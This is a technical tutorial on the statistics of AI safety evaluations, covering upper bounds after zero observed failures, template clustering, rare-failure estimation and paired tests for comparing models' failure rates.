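If n independent items each fail with probability p, the probability that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability would be exactly 5%:

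(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For model C, the bound is 0.60%. It equals the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with the whole 5% error at the upper end.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually credit it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications that had not occurred in a series of more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it conservative.

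| Upper bound | Clean independent items needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure on 500 items would raise the bound from 0.60% to 0.95%.

A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Its upper limit after zero failures solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025 and is about 3.7/n, or 0.74% for model C. Published bounds are not always labeled as one-sided or two-sided. Eypasch and colleagues, for example, call 3/n the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, although it is the one-sided bound. A comparison of models A and C should use the same kind of limit for both, so model C's one-sided limit of 0.60% should be compared with model A's one-sided limit of 3.37%.

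The Bayesian upper bound depends more on the prior when no failure is observed than when ten are. A uniform prior gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is again 0.60% for model C, but the Jeffreys prior gives 0.38%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions here, and recommends a prior that uses the available information. It also warns that a cautious bound can distort later calculations. For instance, model C's expected failure rate under a uniform prior is 0.2%, so using the 0.6% bound in a cost estimate triples the expected number of failures.

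### What counts as one item

The bound depends heavily on the unit the evaluator counts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an evaluation procedure would report a real signal in a machine component that had none. This happened for none of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gives 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components and presents the 54-unit count only as a description.

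If model C attempted each of its 500 prompts ten times without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.06% on its average failure rate for these exact prompts. The bound holds even if some prompts are more likely to fail than others, because the probability of a run with no failures is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), which never exceeds (1 − p̄)ⁿ. However, the bound doesn't extend to a new suite.

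An upper bound on the average failure rate can be far below the rate for an individual prompt. Five attempts without a failure on one prompt bound that prompt's failure rate at only 45%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts, with five attempts per prompt in one run and 150 in another. Qwen 2.5 7B had no failure in five attempts on 4,923 prompts, but failed at least once in the longer run on 790 of them, or 16%. Gemma 3n E4B had no failure in five attempts on 5,610 prompts, but failed at least once in the longer run on 214 of them, or 4%. The failure rate per attempt was nearly the same in both runs, so five attempts per prompt measured the average well but missed many of the prompts on which the models could fail.

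*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound, for each prompt, on the number of attempts needed to produce an unsafe response. The method trains a model to predict this number, then calibrates the prediction so that the bound holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. Attempts on the same prompt can depend on each other, as they do when an attacker adapts to each reply. But the prompts must be independent draws, so a suite built from templates doesn't meet the conditions.

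### Model C's bound for new templates

For new templates, the evaluator has to allow for correlation. Model C's results can't be used to estimate ρ, so the evaluator must estimate it from other models' results or assume a value.

If the 50 templates are independent draws, the rule can be applied to whole templates without knowing ρ. If none of the 50 produces a failure, the upper bound on the share of templates that would produce at least one failure in ten variants is 5.8%. The failure rate per prompt is this share multiplied by the average proportion of variants that fail in such a template. If all ten variants fail, the bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. If only one does, the bound is 0.58%, about the same as under independence.

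Model A's failing templates averaged 2.5 failures each, which would give model C an upper bound of 1.5%. Model B's averaged 7.3, which would give 4.3%. Both bounds are rough because the averages come from four templates for model A and three for model B.

Using another model's ρ narrows the range of possible upper bounds but doesn't determine a single one. The simplest method puts the effective sample size into the exact formula. With model A's ρ of 0.26, model C has 151 effective prompts, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/151) = 2.0%.

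The beta-binomial model instead spreads failure rates continuously across templates. With average failure rate θ and d = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all ten variants of a template pass is

(1 − dθ/d)(1 − dθ/(d + 1)) … (1 − dθ/(d + 9)).

The probability that all 50 templates are clean is 5% when each template is clean with probability 0.05^(1/50), or 94.2%. With d = 2.85, this happens at θ = 1.3%.

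Alternatively, a few bad templates may each fail 26% of the time while the others never fail. A bad template passes all ten variants with probability 0.74¹⁰, or 5%, so the suite would probably have exposed any bad template it contained. If w is the share of bad templates, each template is clean with probability 1 − 0.95w. Setting this to 94.2% gives w = 6.1%, and a failure rate of 0.061 × 0.26, or 1.6%. (The exact ρ in this case is 0.25. Raising it to 0.26 gives a bound of 1.65%.)

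| Assumption about model C's failures | Bound with model A's ρ, 0.26 | Bound with model B's ρ, 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial spread across templates | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| A few bad templates, no failures elsewhere | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Effective sample size in the exact formula | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The bound therefore depends on how failures concentrate, which ρ only partly describes. If a few templates always failed and all the others shared a small background failure rate, the bound would be only 0.8% with ρ still at 0.26, because the background failures would soon show up somewhere in the suite. The bound for this ρ is highest when a few templates are bad and the rest never fail, because this pattern is the hardest to detect.

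Kaur calls the effective sample size a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial or similar model instead. That is right in principle, since 151 effective prompts are not real trials. For model C, however, the heuristic gives a higher upper bound than any distribution of template failure rates with the same ρ, while the beta-binomial gives a lower bound than a distribution with a few bad templates. The heuristic is therefore a sensible default after zero failures. Model C's evaluator could report an upper bound of 0.6% for these exact prompts and 2.0% for prompts from new templates. The second figure rises to 5.0% if model C's failures cluster as strongly as model B's.

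### Doubt about independence itself

These bounds still assume that the templates are independent, but a shared generator could make them dependent without any sign in the results. Engineers face the same problem when safety-critical software passes thousands of tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, quantify doubt about independence and include it in the analysis.

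Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few prior beliefs, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, rather than a complete prior. Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the software after testing.

The model for the tests has two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n clean tests is

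(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of no failures reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before, and the probability is 1 − x however many tests there are. A system with a 1% failure rate would then have a 99% chance of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to assessors who can justify only very limited beliefs. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ before testing that the failure rate is at most ε, gives probability φ to positive correlation, and rules out negative correlation. If φ is at most 1 − θ, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below b after n clean tests is

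θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)].

The last term in the denominator represents a system that just misses the target and whose tests all have the same outcome. It is the only term that doesn't shrink as n grows. The table applies the formula to a suite like model C's, with θ = 75%, ε = 0.1% and b = 1%.

| Clean tests | Confidence, no doubt about independence | Confidence, 5% doubt |
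|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 85% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

With a 5% doubt, more passed tests eventually lower the assessor's confidence. A system with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 5,000 independent tests less than 1% of the time, so perfect correlation becomes the more likely explanation for the passes. If the assessor believes the system may be perfect (ε = 0), confidence levels off at θ/[θ + φ(1 − b)], or 94% in this example, instead of falling. Salako and Zhao consider perfection plausible for simple nuclear protection systems but not for the machine-learned software in self-driving cars. Perfection is hardly more plausible for a language model than for that software.

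Even a very small doubt about independence can raise the upper bound substantially. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.0047% if the tests are independent, but a 0.35% doubt about independence raises it more than 2,000-fold. Allowing for negative correlation has almost no effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

A few failures can help, because a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty after enough further successes, although this may take very many tests.

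Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption for 50 different templates, and the falling confidence is a worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's beliefs. The analysis is still a useful warning about faults that affect a whole suite. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and checks that miss failures, and an automated judge can be such a check. More prompts from the same generator, labeled by the same judge, can't rule out either fault. Running the suite on a model known to fail would help more.

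### How far a clean result should move belief

A confidence bound lists the failure rates that a clean result excludes. Kaur asks how much the result should change someone's belief about which of two particular rates is true. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate p₁ divided by its probability at the lower rate p₀:

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

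AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 59.4% chance of passing all of them, and one with a 0.05% rate would have a 77.1% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44% after seeing no failures.

For 520 clean prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.57%. Failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are both well below that bound, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean prompts, whereas shifting the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% tenfold takes 4,602. The likelihood ratio also depends on which rates are compared. Comparing a rate of 0.1% with a rate of zero gives a ratio of 0.59, which is the strongest evidence that 520 clean prompts can provide against 0.1%.

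Clean results are much more informative about common failures. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio after 520 clean prompts is 0.07. Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above 0.13% and the lower one is half of it. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is easy to misread because, as Kaur notes, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate when the higher one is above about 0.27%. A rate that high would usually produce more failures.

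How much evidence a decision requires depends on how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the likelihood ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower must fall to 0.01 to justify release. This takes 915 prompts without a failure when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

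A more discriminating test can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Kaur imagines a series of expert attacks that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one series failed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.11, about the same as from 4,400 clean prompts if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. The attack success rates are invented. In practice, evaluators would have to measure the rate on a model known to be unsafe and at least bound it for acceptable ones.

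Correlation weakens the evidence further. For model C's 500 prompts, the likelihood ratio between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.78 under independence and 0.89 under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.26. Clustering therefore removes about half of the ratio's already small shift from 1.

From the 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card, Kaur calculates a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response out of five, the observed rate per response would be between 4 and 20 in 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.22%. If no response had been harmful, the 328 prompts would have supported an upper bound of 0.9% for similar new prompts, but not the 0.18% that comes from treating the 1,640 responses as independent.

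### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers also use clean results to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In their 2026 workshop paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. The evaluator fixes a threshold rate in advance and claims absence only if so few successes would be improbable at that rate. With no successes, the calculation is the same as for the upper bound. They find that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims imply.

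They also propose a sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and can stop early. When the capability is truly absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than larger fixed tests that tolerate a few successes. Those larger tests are useful because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail a 299-trial test with no tolerance 26% of the time. Establishing a rate below 1% still takes at least 299 clean trials, because with fewer, a model with a rate of exactly 1% would pass too often.

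Testing several capabilities requires a stricter error limit for each. The Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, divides the 5% error by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, the rule of three becomes 5.3/n, and an upper bound of 1% requires 528 trials without a failure for each capability instead of 299.

This correction requires a list of capabilities. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses failures nobody has listed by bounding the total probability of all failure modes that have not yet appeared. The bound is designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks it during testing.

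### Estimating failures too rare to count

Direct testing needs about 30,000 prompts with no failures to put an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate, so researchers have looked for ways to make failures more common during the test and then correct for the change.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, change which prompts the model receives. The title refers to a success rate of 99.999%. They built about 100,000 versions of each of nine mathematics templates by varying names and numbers, and found that failures were highly concentrated. In three examples with different models and templates, a single value, such as the fraction 2/7, accounted for 81% to 86% of failures. Their method has four steps:

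1. Run the model on a random sample of prompts.
2. Raise the sampling probability of the values that appear in the failures, and repeat with new prompts.
3. Draw prompts from a mixture of the learned distribution and the original one.
4. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new probability, and average over all prompts.

In importance sampling, a failure on a prompt that is 20 times as likely under the new distribution counts one twentieth as much. The estimate is right on average if every prompt that can fail could be selected. The method needs fewer prompts only if failures also concentrate on a few values.

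For the same interval width, the method reduced the number of prompts needed by up to 156-fold, but in some settings by almost nothing. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where a failure meant a wrong majority vote among 16 answers. With votes among four answers, the reduction on the same template was very small, so the method may help little with ordinary single attempts. Kim and colleagues checked the coverage of their 99% intervals on 100 repeated samples and reported only settings where it was within one percentage point of 99%. An evaluator with a single sample can't make that selection. The method also needs some observed failures to learn from, and its estimate covers versions of one template rather than new templates.

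Other methods change the model instead of the prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer the model toward harmful outputs, then weight each output by its probability under the original model relative to the steered one. To keep the two models close, they can have the steered model generate only the beginning of a response and the original model generate the rest.

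Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change that safety training made to a model. They compare the probabilities of each next word before and after training, then push them in the opposite direction. A number α measures the shift. It is −1 for the safety-trained model, 0 for the model before training, and positive for versions that fail more often. ALE first scans unlabeled outputs to find a value α* where failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still appears to change steadily with α. It then labels one batch of outputs at α* and extrapolates down to the target value β:

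P(β) = P(α*) · exp[(β − α*)s].

ALE calculates the slope s from the word probabilities in the sampled failures, so it doesn't need labeled batches at several values of α. In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5, and the safety-trained model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimated failure rate for that model would be 0.0032%, but if it were 1.35, the estimate would be 0.0072%. The estimate is therefore sensitive to small errors in the slope and to any bend in the line between the two points.

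Importance sampling on the same batch requires the amplified model to produce the kinds of failure that matter in the target model, but it doesn't assume a straight line. Reichherzer and colleagues tested both approaches on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, that they could also measure by direct counting. ALE's extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of them. Among the 12 rates for longer programs, its largest errors were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling was often more accurate when amplification reproduced the target's failures, but in one case where amplification reproduced none of them, the estimate was 1.3% of the direct count.

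The intervals were less reliable than the estimates. For 5 of the 12 longer-program rates, the 95% interval for the ratio of ALE's estimate to the direct count excluded 1. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the error from assuming a straight line, so ALE's results are not upper bounds in the sense of the rule of three. The tests covered only one 8-billion-parameter model on fixed coding prompts, and the method requires access to the word probabilities of both versions of the model. For now, these techniques are better suited to finding failures and estimating roughly how often they occur than to guaranteeing a bound.

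## Comparing the failure rates of two models

Model B failed on 22 of the 500 prompts and model A on 10, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. A developer choosing between two models, or checking whether a new version is worse than the old one, needs a confidence interval for the difference. The width of that interval depends on whether both models attempted the same prompts and whether the claim covers templates outside the test suite.

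### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two models' failure rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can mislead. The Wilson intervals for A (1.1% to 3.6%) and B (2.9% to 6.6%) overlap, but if the prompts are independent, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists made the mistake of inferring from overlap that there may be no difference.

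Checking whether two models' separate 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference in failure rates, because independent errors partly cancel. If both rates have standard error s, their difference has standard error √2·s. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, making the difference significant at the 5% level, when the difference exceeds 1.96 × √2·s ≈ 2.77s. The separate intervals don't overlap only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s. Requiring a gap between them therefore gives a false positive rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%.

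The shortcut is reliable in one direction. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, points out that two 95% intervals that don't overlap imply a significant difference. This assumes that each interval allows for clustering. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking for overlap matches a 5% test most closely when the intervals are at the 84% level. That level would also suit models A and B if they had attempted different prompts. Because they attempted the same ones, the right level is about 69%, so it is simpler to compute the interval for the difference directly.

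### Models run on different items

Sometimes the two models attempted different prompts, or their developers published only the totals. The variances of the two rates then add up, and the Wald interval for the difference is

p̂_B − p̂_A ± z√(p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_B(1 − p̂_B)/n_B).

For models A and B, the standard error is 1.11 points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 4.6 points.

This interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate when there are few failures. Newcombe's interval avoids it by building on the Wilson limits. Write l and u for a model's lower and upper Wilson limits. The limits for the difference are

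lower: (p̂_B − p̂_A) − √((p̂_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p̂_A)²)

upper: (p̂_B − p̂_A) + √((u_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − l_A)²).

The lower limit of Newcombe's interval accounts for both B's true failure rate being lower than observed and A's being higher, since each would make the true difference smaller than the observed one. For models A and B, the interval runs from 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same failure rate. It takes the total of 32 failures as given and treats them as a random draw from the 1,000 attempts. Model A would have 10 or fewer of the failures in 2.3% of draws and 22 or more in another 2.3%, so the p-value is 0.047.

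The choice of method can determine whether the interval for a difference in failure rates includes zero. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno et al., 2026) tested whether language models adapt their answers to a description of the user's current state, such as focused or depleted. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases when the models received this description with instructions on how to respond to it, and in 1 of 72 without the description or the instructions. The difference is 6.9 percentage points. The paper reports a Newcombe interval of −0.6 to 15.7 points, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116. The Wald interval would have run from 0.01 to 13.9 points, just excluding zero.

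Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the imbalance hypothesis-generating, which is fair. The calculation also treats the two groups as independent, although both are prompting conditions tested on the same four models and the same pool of scenarios. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, accounted for 8 of the study's 13 failures across all five conditions. Matching the cases by model and scenario would have used the data better.

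Bowyer and colleagues simulated unpaired comparisons with 3 to 100 independent questions per model and found that the Wald interval's coverage was far too low when there were few questions. The Bayesian interval did well at every size. It is the middle 95% of the differences between random draws from the two models' posterior distributions. For models A and B, it runs from 0.2 to 4.7 points. Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's interval better than Wald's but harder to implement, though it takes only two lines of arithmetic once the Wilson limits are known.

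For a claim about new templates, the Wilson limits in Newcombe's formula should use the effective sample sizes, 151 for A and 58 for B, which gives an interval from −2.4 to 11.2 points. The evaluator should estimate the design effect separately for each model. Żatuchin notes that pooling the two groups counts the difference between them as variation among clusters, which inflates the design effect most when the difference is large. In one comparison from that study, the design effect was 3.83 within groups and 5.35 when pooled.

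### Models run on the same items

Models A and B attempted the same 500 prompts, so each prompt falls into one of four groups.

| | Model B fails | Model B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Model A passes | 14 | 476 | 490 |
| Total | 22 | 478 | 500 |

The difference comes entirely from the 16 prompts on which only one model failed. McNemar's exact test uses just these discordant prompts. If the models had the same failure probability on every prompt, each discordant prompt would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 in 16 tosses has a probability of

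2 × (1 + 16 + 120)/2¹⁶ = 0.004.

Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.047 for the same totals. McNemar's test gives a much smaller one because it also takes into account that B failed 8 of the 10 prompts that A failed.

McNemar's test has several versions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares 19 models using a normal approximation with a continuity correction, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two discordant counts. For A and B, this gives a p-value of 0.006, compared with 0.003 without the correction and 0.002 with the mid-p version, so the choice makes no practical difference for these two models. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the error rates and power of these versions and concluded that the exact test is too conservative and that the mid-p and uncorrected tests are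 better.

The 484 prompts on which the models agree don't affect the test, but they do affect the size of the difference. A split of 14 to 2 means 2.4 points on 500 prompts and 24 points on 50. The paired standard error includes them through n:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(16 − 144/500)/500 = 0.79 points.

The paired Wald interval runs from 0.8 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.2 to 4.6 for the unpaired one. Pairing cut the variance by about half.

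Miller shows where the reduction comes from. With one attempt per prompt, the paired variance equals the unpaired variance minus 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' failure probabilities on the same prompt. If both models find the same prompts difficult, that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. The luck of each attempt doesn't cancel, since each model's output is a separate random draw. Miller recommends publishing the correlation r between the two models' scores, because readers can then compute the paired standard error from the separate ones:

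√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B).

For A and B, r is 0.53. If r is not reported, the failure totals still limit its possible values. Models with 10 and 22 failures have between 12 and 32 discordant prompts, so the paired standard error is between 0.68 and 1.13 points. The unpaired standard error, 1.11 points, is close to the top of this range. When failures are rare and prompts are independent, the unpaired interval is therefore a safe substitute for the paired one, although it is often much too wide.

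Tango's interval improves on the paired Wald interval in the same way that Wilson's improves on Wald's for a single rate. It keeps every candidate difference Δ for which

(b − c − nΔ) / √(n[2q + Δ(1 − Δ)])

lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Here b counts the prompts on which only B failed and c those on which only A failed. For each Δ, q is the probability of an A-only failure that best fits the data, given that the true difference is Δ. At Δ = 0 the expression reduces to the uncorrected McNemar statistic, (b − c)/√(b + c), so the interval and the test always agree about zero. For A and B, Tango's interval runs from 1.0 to 4.3 points.

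### Clustered pairs

McNemar's test treats model B's 14 extra failures as independent, but they come from only three templates. The difference in failures, B minus A, is +6, +5 and +3 in templates 1 to 3, −1 in each of templates 4 and 5, and zero in the other 45.

The clustered standard error for a paired difference works like the one for a single rate, with each template's difference D_c in place of its failure count. On average, a template has 12/50 = 0.24 more failures for B than for A, so

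SE = √(Σ(D_c − 0.24)²)/500 = √69.12/500 = 1.66 points.

The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 5.7 points and includes zero.

| Interval for the difference, B minus A | Lower limit, points | Upper limit, points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired Wald, independent prompts | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Unpaired Newcombe, independent prompts | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Paired Wald, independent prompts | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Paired Tango, independent prompts | 1.0 | 4.3 |
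| Unpaired Newcombe, effective sample sizes | −2.4 | 11.2 |
| Paired Wald, clustered by template | −0.9 | 5.7 |

The normal approximation behind the last row is doubtful because only five templates have a non-zero difference. A sign-flip test doesn't need it. If the models behaved alike, swapping their labels within any template would produce an equally likely result. The test keeps the size of each template's difference, tries every combination of signs, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 12. Five non-zero differences have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. Eight of them give a total of at least 12 or at most −12, so the p-value is 8/32 = 0.25.

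The exact McNemar test applies the same procedure to prompts instead of templates, and its p-value was 0.004. The evidence seemed strong only because the test treated related failures, such as the five extra ones in template 2, as independent results. Even if all five non-zero differences between templates had favoured model A, the sign-flip test on templates would have given a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. A sign-flip test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six clusters show a difference, however many prompts each cluster contains.

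For these exact 500 prompts, the clustering doesn't affect the calculation and McNemar's result is still valid, so B is very probably worse on this suite. A high p-value for new templates means only that three templates are too few to show whether B would be worse on the next 50, not that the two models are equally safe.

Published comparisons often ignore the clustering. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, applies the exact McNemar test to individual tokens (words or parts of words). A model that misreads a sentence may get several of its tokens wrong, so the p-values are probably too small. A sign-flip test would avoid this if it flipped the differences between the models together for all tokens in a sentence.

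### Why a single model's design effect doesn't fit the difference

The paired difference between the two models' failure rates has its own design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. This factor is 69.12/15.71 = 4.4 for the difference, compared with about 3.3 for model A's rate and 8.6 for model B's. Using A's value for the difference would make the interval too narrow, and using B's would make it too wide.

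The correct factor depends on how much the models' template effects have in common. Templates 1 and 2 are difficult for both models, and the paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. Without pairing, the clustered standard error of the difference would be 2.91 points instead of 1.66. In an extreme case, two models might fail equally often in every template but on different prompts. Each model's own rate could then have a large design effect, but the design effect of the difference would be zero because the models' rates would be equal in every template. The factor can also exceed both single-model values if one model is worse on some templates and the other is worse on different ones. The evaluator should therefore compute the factor from the differences between the models.

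Pairing makes the differences between models larger relative to their standard errors in the study by Żatuchin, where all four models answered the same 120 prompts five times. GPT-5.6 Sol named a professional in 21.8% of answers and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. This gap is 6.0 standard errors in an ordinary unpaired test and 6.9 when the models are compared within prompts. Dividing the unpaired figure by the square root of 5.9, the design effect for the overall naming rate, would reduce it to 2.5, but Żatuchin points out that this correction goes in the wrong direction because every model answered every prompt. For Grok 4.5 (38.0%) and Perplexity Sonar Pro (34.0%), pairing raises the figure from 1.4 to 1.8, which is still not significant.

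These within-prompt tests apply only to the 120 prompts in the study. The accompanying permutation test shuffles single answers within a prompt, so it would also detect a difference between models that differ on particular prompts but have the same average failure rate. To support a claim about new prompts, a test should swap all five of one model's answers to a prompt with all five of the other model's.

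In the same study, nine English prompts had exact translations into a local language. The models named a professional in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. Fisher's test, which treats all 360 answers as independent, gives a p-value of 0.000007. A sign-flip test on the nine pairs of prompts, which allows for correlation between answers to the same prompt, gives 0.095, even though the average gap is 21 percentage points.

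### Simulations of paired comparisons

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons. They drew each model's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew a correlation that was usually positive. For each question, they then drew two normally distributed values with that correlation, one per model, and counted a positive value as a success.

All the non-Bayesian methods the paper tested, which included the paired Wald interval but not Tango's interval, had far too little coverage when there were few questions. The paired Bayesian method, which fits the same model that generated the data, had good coverage and narrower intervals than the unpaired Bayesian method. The paper recommends the paired method, with the unpaired one as a reasonable alternative that is easier to implement. In further tests with fixed success rates, the paired Wald and Bayesian intervals had similar coverage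 when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian interval had better coverage as the gap between the models grew.

The questions within each simulated suite were independent and the lowest fixed failure rate was 5%, so the results are limited evidence about rare failures and don't cover clustered pairs. As with the beta-binomial method, the 10,000 draws in the recommended code are too few for a suite like this one. For models A and B, only about nine draws would have both failure rates inside their Wilson intervals.

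### Ratios of small rates

Readers often find "B fails 2.2 times as often as A" easier to grasp than a difference of 2.4 points. The usual interval for a ratio is calculated from its logarithm, whose paired variance is (b + c)/(x_A·x_B), where x_A and x_B are the two failure counts. For A and B, this variance is 16/220, and the interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.7. If either model has no failures, the logarithm is not finite and the formula cannot be used, but the difference can still have an interval.

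Clustering can produce a misleading result here. The template version of the formula gives an interval of 1.5 to 3.3, which is narrower than the ordinary interval and excludes 1, so the difference seems significant again. The interval is narrow because the ratios in templates 1 and 2 (10 to 4 and 9 to 4) happen to be close to the overall ratio of 2.2. A ratio of 1 is the same hypothesis as a difference of zero, which the sign-flip test doesn't reject. When few clusters contain failures, the evaluator should test the difference and report the ratio only as a description.

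### Showing that a new model is no worse

Developers often want to claim that a new version is no worse than the previous one, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish this. If B were the new version and A the old one, the clustered interval would include zero, but also an increase of 5.7 points in the failure rate.

A non-inferiority claim needs a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that the developer would accept. The developer sets the margin before the test, and the claim holds only if the upper limit of the interval for the new model's failure rate minus the old model's is below it. Suppose A replaced B and the margin were 1 point. The interval for A minus B runs from −5.7 to 0.9 points, so A would narrowly pass, although the data don't show that A is better.

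Arroyo Gallego and colleagues apply this reasoning to costs. Adding the user's state and the response instructions reduced the priced cost of single-turn answers by 22% to 47%, but the researchers could not show that the answers were at least as correct. They therefore describe a change in resource use and do not claim greater efficiency.

For rare failures, the margin has to be small. A margin of 1 point would let a model's failure rate rise from 2% to nearly 3%, which is nearly 50% more failures. Small increases can also add up over successive releases. If the tests are precise enough, five versions that each add 0.5 points would all pass a 1-point margin and leave the failure rate 2.5 points higher. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor prevents this.

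### Comparing many models

Comparing every pair of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests. For twenty equally safe models, that is 190 tests, and about nine or ten would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Holm's correction limits the probability of one or more such errors to 5%. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. In PresenceBench, it raised the p-value of 0.116 to 0.579.

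For the three models in the running example, the uncorrected p-values are as follows.

| Pair | Failures of only one model | McNemar, by prompt | Sign-flip, by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 and 14 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 10 and 0 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| B and C | 22 and 0 | under 0.000001 | 0.25 |

All three McNemar results remain significant after Holm's correction, but none of the template-level results was significant even before correction. Model B failed 22 times and model C never failed, but B's failures fall in only three templates, so the template-level p-value for this comparison can't be lower than 2/8.

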